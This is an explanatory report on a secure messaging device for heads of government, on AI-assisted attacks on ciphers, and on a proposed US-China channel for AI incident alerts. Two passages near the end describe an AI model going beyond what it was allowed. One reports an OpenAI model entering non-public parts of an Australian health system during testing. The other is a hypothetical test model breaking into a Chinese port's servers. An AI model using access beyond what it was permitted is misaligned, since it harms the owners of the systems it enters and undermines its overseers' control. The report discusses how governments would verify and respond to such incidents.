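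Theft is a much greater threat to a symmetric key than heavy use. American guidance for AES-GCM allows about four billion messages per key when the nonces are random, and the two leaders would need more than eight million years to send that many. But a thief who copied the key from a captured Puck could read every message an eavesdropper had recorded since the last key exchange. To prevent this, the Puck can replace its key with a hash of that key after each message and erase the old one. The thief could then read only messages sent after the key was copied.

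In-person exchange becomes laborious as the network grows. Nine states need 36 exchanges for every pair to communicate, and 14 states need 91. *Last Chance* suggests public-key methods for wider versions of the system, where parties may have no chance to meet.

### When ciphers age

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits, so a forgery that should take 2^128 steps would take about 2^64. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* points out that the model needed no fundamentally new mathematics and had applied known methods more thoroughly than people had. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days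 After RSA-260* (September 2026).

RSA, a much older public-key method, has weakened as well. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, November 2026) describes one weakness that bypasses older signature protections and another that concerns breaking many keys together.

Symmetric ciphers have held up better. Anthropic's model also improved an attack on AES, but only on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, while AES-256 has 14. Even then, the attacker would need 2^105 encryptions of data he had chosen. The two leaders in the example would encrypt about a million (2^20) blocks of data in ten years. Cryptography Engineering attributes the difference to the neat mathematical structure that a public-key method needs. That structure contains a hidden shortcut for the key's owner, and an attacker may find another. The designers of a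 symmetric cipher can make it as messy as they like.

CATALINK's messages would therefore have survived the discoveries of 2026, but some of its other parts might be less safe. The security key uses public-key signatures, and the check on the Puck's firmware may use them too. An attacker who learned to forge those signatures could install false firmware that read messages before the Puck encrypted them. The component that makes the first check is supposed to be impossible to modify, so nobody could update its signature method. The designers could store a hash of the approved firmware in that component, or put the component on a small chip that technicians replace under guard.

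Replacing a message cipher is easier. Officials can agree on a new cipher when they meet to exchange keys, then remove the old one from both devices. The Pucks should not negotiate a cipher over the network, because an attacker who interfered might make them use the weakest one they both support. Two especially wary governments could encrypt each message twice, with different ciphers and unrelated keys, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both. That would add only 28 bytes to a message. A new cipher can't protect messages that someone has already recorded, so governments should replace a cipher when it starts to look doubtful, before someone breaks it.

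### The person at the keyboard

Encryption can show that a message came from a device holding the right key, but not who typed it or whether they were coerced. A general who seized the president's Puck, password and security key in a coup could send valid messages, and so could a president held at gunpoint.

The designers propose distress codes, innocent-looking phrases that warn the other side of trouble. For example, a president could write "with respect" instead of "respectfully", and a captor would not notice. The method fails if the captor has learned the codes, and a tired leader could send one by mistake. Requiring two officials to log in would make it harder for one person to take over the device, but would make it unusable if either official were dead or out of reach.

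Text makes impersonation easier in one way, because the other leader hears no familiar voice, but a call would offer less reassurance than it once did now that AI can imitate voices and faces. The leaders could better check each other's identity by asking about something they discussed privately when they met.

The repository proposes restricting CATALINK to heads of government and their official successors, so that recipients can be sure a message represents the state's position. This works only if the other side knows who the successor is, and it may not know after an attack on a capital.

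Symmetric keys also allow forgery. Both Pucks hold the key for each direction, so either government could forge a message from the other and show it to its allies. The allies could not tell which government was lying, much as with the seismic sensors whose key the monitoring state had kept. Digital signatures would settle such disputes, but leaders may speak more frankly if the other side cannot prove what they wrote.

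### Parts and jamming

Governments that adopt CATALINK would buy the parts and build the devices themselves, so no single company could rig all of them as Crypto AG's owners did. Each government would still depend on its own suppliers. Grosse had planned to use AI to compare a photograph of his workstation's circuit board with the published layout, but he realised that an attacker could swap the removable chips that hold the firmware without changing how the board looks.

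Countries without a suitable chip factory have fewer options. *Last Chance* suggests an independent, neutral manufacturer that governments could audit. Crypto AG's customers also thought they were buying from a neutral country, but German and US intelligence services were behind the company. Germany now sponsors CATALINK, and the project is based in the United States. This is no evidence against CATALINK, whose design anyone can read, but a cautious government will want to examine the chips as well as the design.

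If one side's chip has a rigged random-number generator, a third country might be able to guess its keys. Officials can guard against this by having each side bring random characters to the meeting and hashing the two sets together. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the sets is.

Grosse considers it easy enough to keep a message secret and unaltered, and harder to resist jamming. The commercial networks that people normally use send radio signals on a few well-known frequencies, and an attacker can drown these out with cheap equipment. Sending text slowly helps. A result known as Shannon's law gives the highest rate at which a radio channel can reliably carry data:

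`bits per second = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)`

On a channel 3,000 hertz wide, a signal as strong as the noise can carry up to 3,000 bits per second. If a jammer makes the noise 100 times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 43 bits per second. That is too slow for a telephone call, but a 2,000-byte message could in theory get through in a little over six minutes. Real equipment would do worse, and a stronger jammer could still stop the message.

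The ROCCS is therefore meant to use many frequencies and routes. In a mesh network, each relay passes messages to its neighbours, so traffic can bypass a relay that an enemy has destroyed. A wireless mesh was the only working network in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The designers favour relays on ships because they would probably face fewer regulatory obstacles and would be the most likely to survive an attack. They planned a trial with 1,000 relays, which would show far more about the network's resilience than any calculation. But the network still has to reach each leader, and an enemy who knows where the leader is can concentrate jamming there.

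### Each side's own device, or a report from the other's

If each side builds its own Puck, neither can see what software the other's device is running. The American president's message might be safe in Washington but leak from a badly built device in another capital. Remote attestation seems to offer a solution, since each Puck could contain a commercial security chip that reports which software has started.

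The drawbacks are serious for leaders' devices. At least one government would have to rely on a foreign company's root key, which could be used to forge reports. An adversary would also learn from the reports exactly which firmware version the leader's device was running, and so which known flaws it still had. If the Puck blocked any device that failed the check, an expired certificate or a missed update could cut the link during a crisis.

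Attestation would also prove less here than it does for a cloud customer. A government is entitled to read the messages sent to it and can copy the text from the screen, whatever software the Puck is running. The sender mainly wants to know that no third country can read the messages, and the receiving government wants that too. Each side therefore has good reason to build its own device well, whereas the company at the inspected site may gain by running the wrong software.

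Each government can still measure its own Puck's software when the device starts and compare the result with the published code. In peacetime, the two sides could also let each other's engineers watch a device being built from the shared design, or exchange a few spare Pucks and take them apart. The leaders would use different devices, but an engineer who found a fault in a spare could warn the other side before either leader needed to use theirs.

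## Setting up the US-China channel for AI incidents

No government has a CATALINK device yet. In September 2026, however, the United States and China agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed it to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than a treaty. The two sides did not discuss export controls on AI chips, the issue China most wanted to reopen.

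### Two versions of one agreement

The White House published its statement, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. In both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and say they will establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

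The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the name President Trump prefers. It also announced that both leaders had agreed to use this term, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. In the American text, the dialogue is already established and the next exchange will take place "by" November, while in the Chinese text, the two sides agree to establish the dialogue and the next exchange will take place "in" November.

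These differences are small, and the difference in names is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology. But it could cause trouble when an official has to decide whether to send an alert. A break-in at a bank by a fairly ordinary AI agent is clearly an AI incident, but a lawyer who wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that the agent was far from superintelligent.

The two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Both channels might cover an AI agent that got into a military network, so officials would need to know which one to use.

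### What happened in November

The September announcement evidently left much of the work undone. A week later, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He said the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, and terrorists or other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks.

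Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises. The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. The two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and to discuss keeping human judgment in command. They would also set up a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious incidents involving their models. China's state news agency covered the same speech in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), which mentions the dialogue but not the channel.

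Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel or say whether the dialogue held its own session that month. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

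Even a modest channel has to overcome American officials' dislike of international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, supports talking to China but wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He might see a duty to report incidents by a fixed deadline as a step in that direction.

### What is public about the channel

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public answer to several basic questions.

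| Matter | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an alert | A serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent) | What counts as serious, with examples both sides accept |
| Who runs the channel | Bessent and He discussed it before the summit | Which office sends and receives alerts, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| Response times | Alerts should be prompt | Any deadline for sending, acknowledging or answering one |
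| Technology | It is a "communication channel" | Whether it carries speech or text, and how it protects them |
| What follows an alert | Nothing | Whether the other side must reply, investigate or hold back from retaliating |

No public text says that the channel will use attestation. Berkowitz (2026) mentions a comparison with a Cold War "red telephone" in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but we can't infer the channel's equipment from it. The real link, set up in 1963, carried typed messages.

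Bessent's description of the trigger also leaves a gap, because a government may not know about an incident involving its country's model. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models, and Bessent worries that people can use them anywhere without safeguards. If a criminal in a third country attacks an American hospital with a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing may know nothing about it. Bessent also mentioned a case in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic could well have known about that before the Chinese government did, so the trigger should probably depend on who has the information as well as whose model it is.

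### Senator Cantwell's proposal

On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure channel with China modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) lists the events that would trigger its use: a major AI malfunction, loss of control over an autonomous system, or any other serious incident that threatens either country's security. These triggers are more specific than anything in the two governments' texts, although "serious" still needs a definition.

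The channel is one item in Cantwell's six-point policy proposal, which would also require independent safety audits before a model's release and the reporting of serious failures. The reporting may do more to make the channel useful than the hotline itself, because a government can only warn others about incidents it knows about. Most of the proposal would need new legislation or action by the president. Bessent told Axios that the American government's reviews of new models are still voluntary.

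### Calls that nobody took

The United States and China have had crisis lines before, and the equipment has not been the main problem. In 1998 they agreed to set up a direct telephone link between their leaders. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. China held the 24 people aboard for 11 days. In the first hours after the collision, American officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer the phone.

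In February 2023 a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, and China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Better encryption would have made no difference to the silence in 2001 or the refusal in 2023. The silence probably had something to do with officials not wanting to speak before their leaders had settled on a position, and the refusal was a protest.

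Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, which runs CATALINK, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. A duty officer who exchanges a test message every morning knows that the line works and who is at the other end. Staff who have translated 50 minor alerts will be less likely to mistranslate an important one, and minor alerts also allow them to talk when little is at stake. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes.

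But governments can stop routine contact as easily as they can ignore a phone call. In August 2022, China cancelled several regular military talks with the United States because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Routine contact will therefore help more with accidents that surprise both sides than with crises that arise from an existing dispute. Written alerts would help a little in a dispute, since a minister who refuses to talk may still read a message.

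The recipient also has to understand what the message means. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

### One alert, four questions

Something similar to this kind of alert has already happened between friendly countries. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics system during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen any individual patient's records.

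Suppose an American company is testing a new model's hacking skills, and a mistake in the set-up leaves the model connected to the internet. At 17:10 it breaks into the computers of a Chinese port. The company notices, cuts the connection at 20:40 and informs Washington. At 00:30 the American government alerts Beijing that a model belonging to an American company entered 14 servers at the port by accident, that it copied no files, and that the company has switched it off. The government attaches the hash of the model and a log of 412 connections to the port.

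Chinese officials would first want to know who sent an alert. A digital signature, or an authentication tag made with a key the two governments had exchanged in person, would show that the alert came from the right device, but not who typed it or whether anyone senior had approved it. Encryption that only hides the text does not verify the sender.

The tag or signature also shows whether someone altered the alert on the way, for instance by changing "14 servers" to "4 servers". It cannot reveal that an intruder blocked the whole message, so the two sides should number their messages and acknowledge each one. It also cannot catch a translator's mistakes, which happen after the check.

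Verifying that the attached records are genuine is harder. A signature on the log proves that the American government attached it, but someone might have edited the log before then. Attestation could help if the company had been keeping its log in a trusted execution environment. The chip could then sign a hash of the log, as it can for a test score, and the hash would reveal any later edit. The company must have set this up before the incident, because attesting to a log afterwards proves only what it contained by then.

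Even so, this evidence would satisfy Washington more than Beijing. An American official mainly worries that the company has edited its log to look better, and an attested log makes that harder. A Chinese official worries that the company and its government are lying together, and an American chip maker's root key would offer little protection against that.

Beijing can do a better check, without relying on a trusted chip, by having the port's engineers compare the American log with the port's own network records. Suppose they find all 412 logged connections at the stated times, plus another 19 from the same address that the log omits. The log is then incomplete, but its entries are very likely real, since an invented log would hardly match the port's records so closely.

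The last question is whether the account is true and complete, and cryptography can do little to answer it. The company's logging program may have started late, a second model may have used the same address, or somebody may have removed embarrassing entries before the chip signed the log. "It copied no files" is also a conclusion that someone drew from the records, and it may be an honest mistake. OpenAI's statement about the Australian records has the same limit, because its reliability depends on what the logs covered.

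The alert's most important claim, that the incident was an accident, is also the hardest to check. An American intelligence agency could have directed the model to attack the port, then reported an accident when it feared discovery. The alert would still come from the right device, unaltered, and all 412 connections would be real. Attestation could identify the model and perhaps the instructions it received on one server, but it could not rule out orders from an undeclared computer. Beijing would have to judge from other evidence, such as whether the alert arrived before the port had noticed anything, whether American engineers answered questions, and whether such accidents kept happening at places of military interest.

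At half past midnight, the company has had less than four hours to investigate, so its first account will probably contain errors. But if Washington waits until it is sure, the port may find the intruder first and assume an attack. It is better to send the alert early and mark each statement as confirmed or suspected. Both governments would have to accept this practice beforehand. Otherwise, an honest correction the next morning, from 14 servers to 23, would make the first alert look like a lie.

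### What a government might refuse to disclose

Washington would have reasons to withhold details even if the whole incident was an accident. The model's weights and full instructions are commercial secrets, and sharing them would also reveal how well American models can attack computers. If American spies noticed the intrusion before the company did, explaining how they noticed it would reveal that they were already watching the port. China would also have reasons to stay silent. If it confirmed that the model reached 14 servers, the Americans would learn which of the port's defences had failed, and Beijing may not want to admit what those servers were for.

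Both sides could probably share the times, the network addresses and the hashes of any files the model left behind, which would let the port's engineers find and remove those files. They would also need to know which software flaw the model used, because another intruder could get in the same way until they repair it. But an American intelligence agency might want to keep that flaw secret and use it later.
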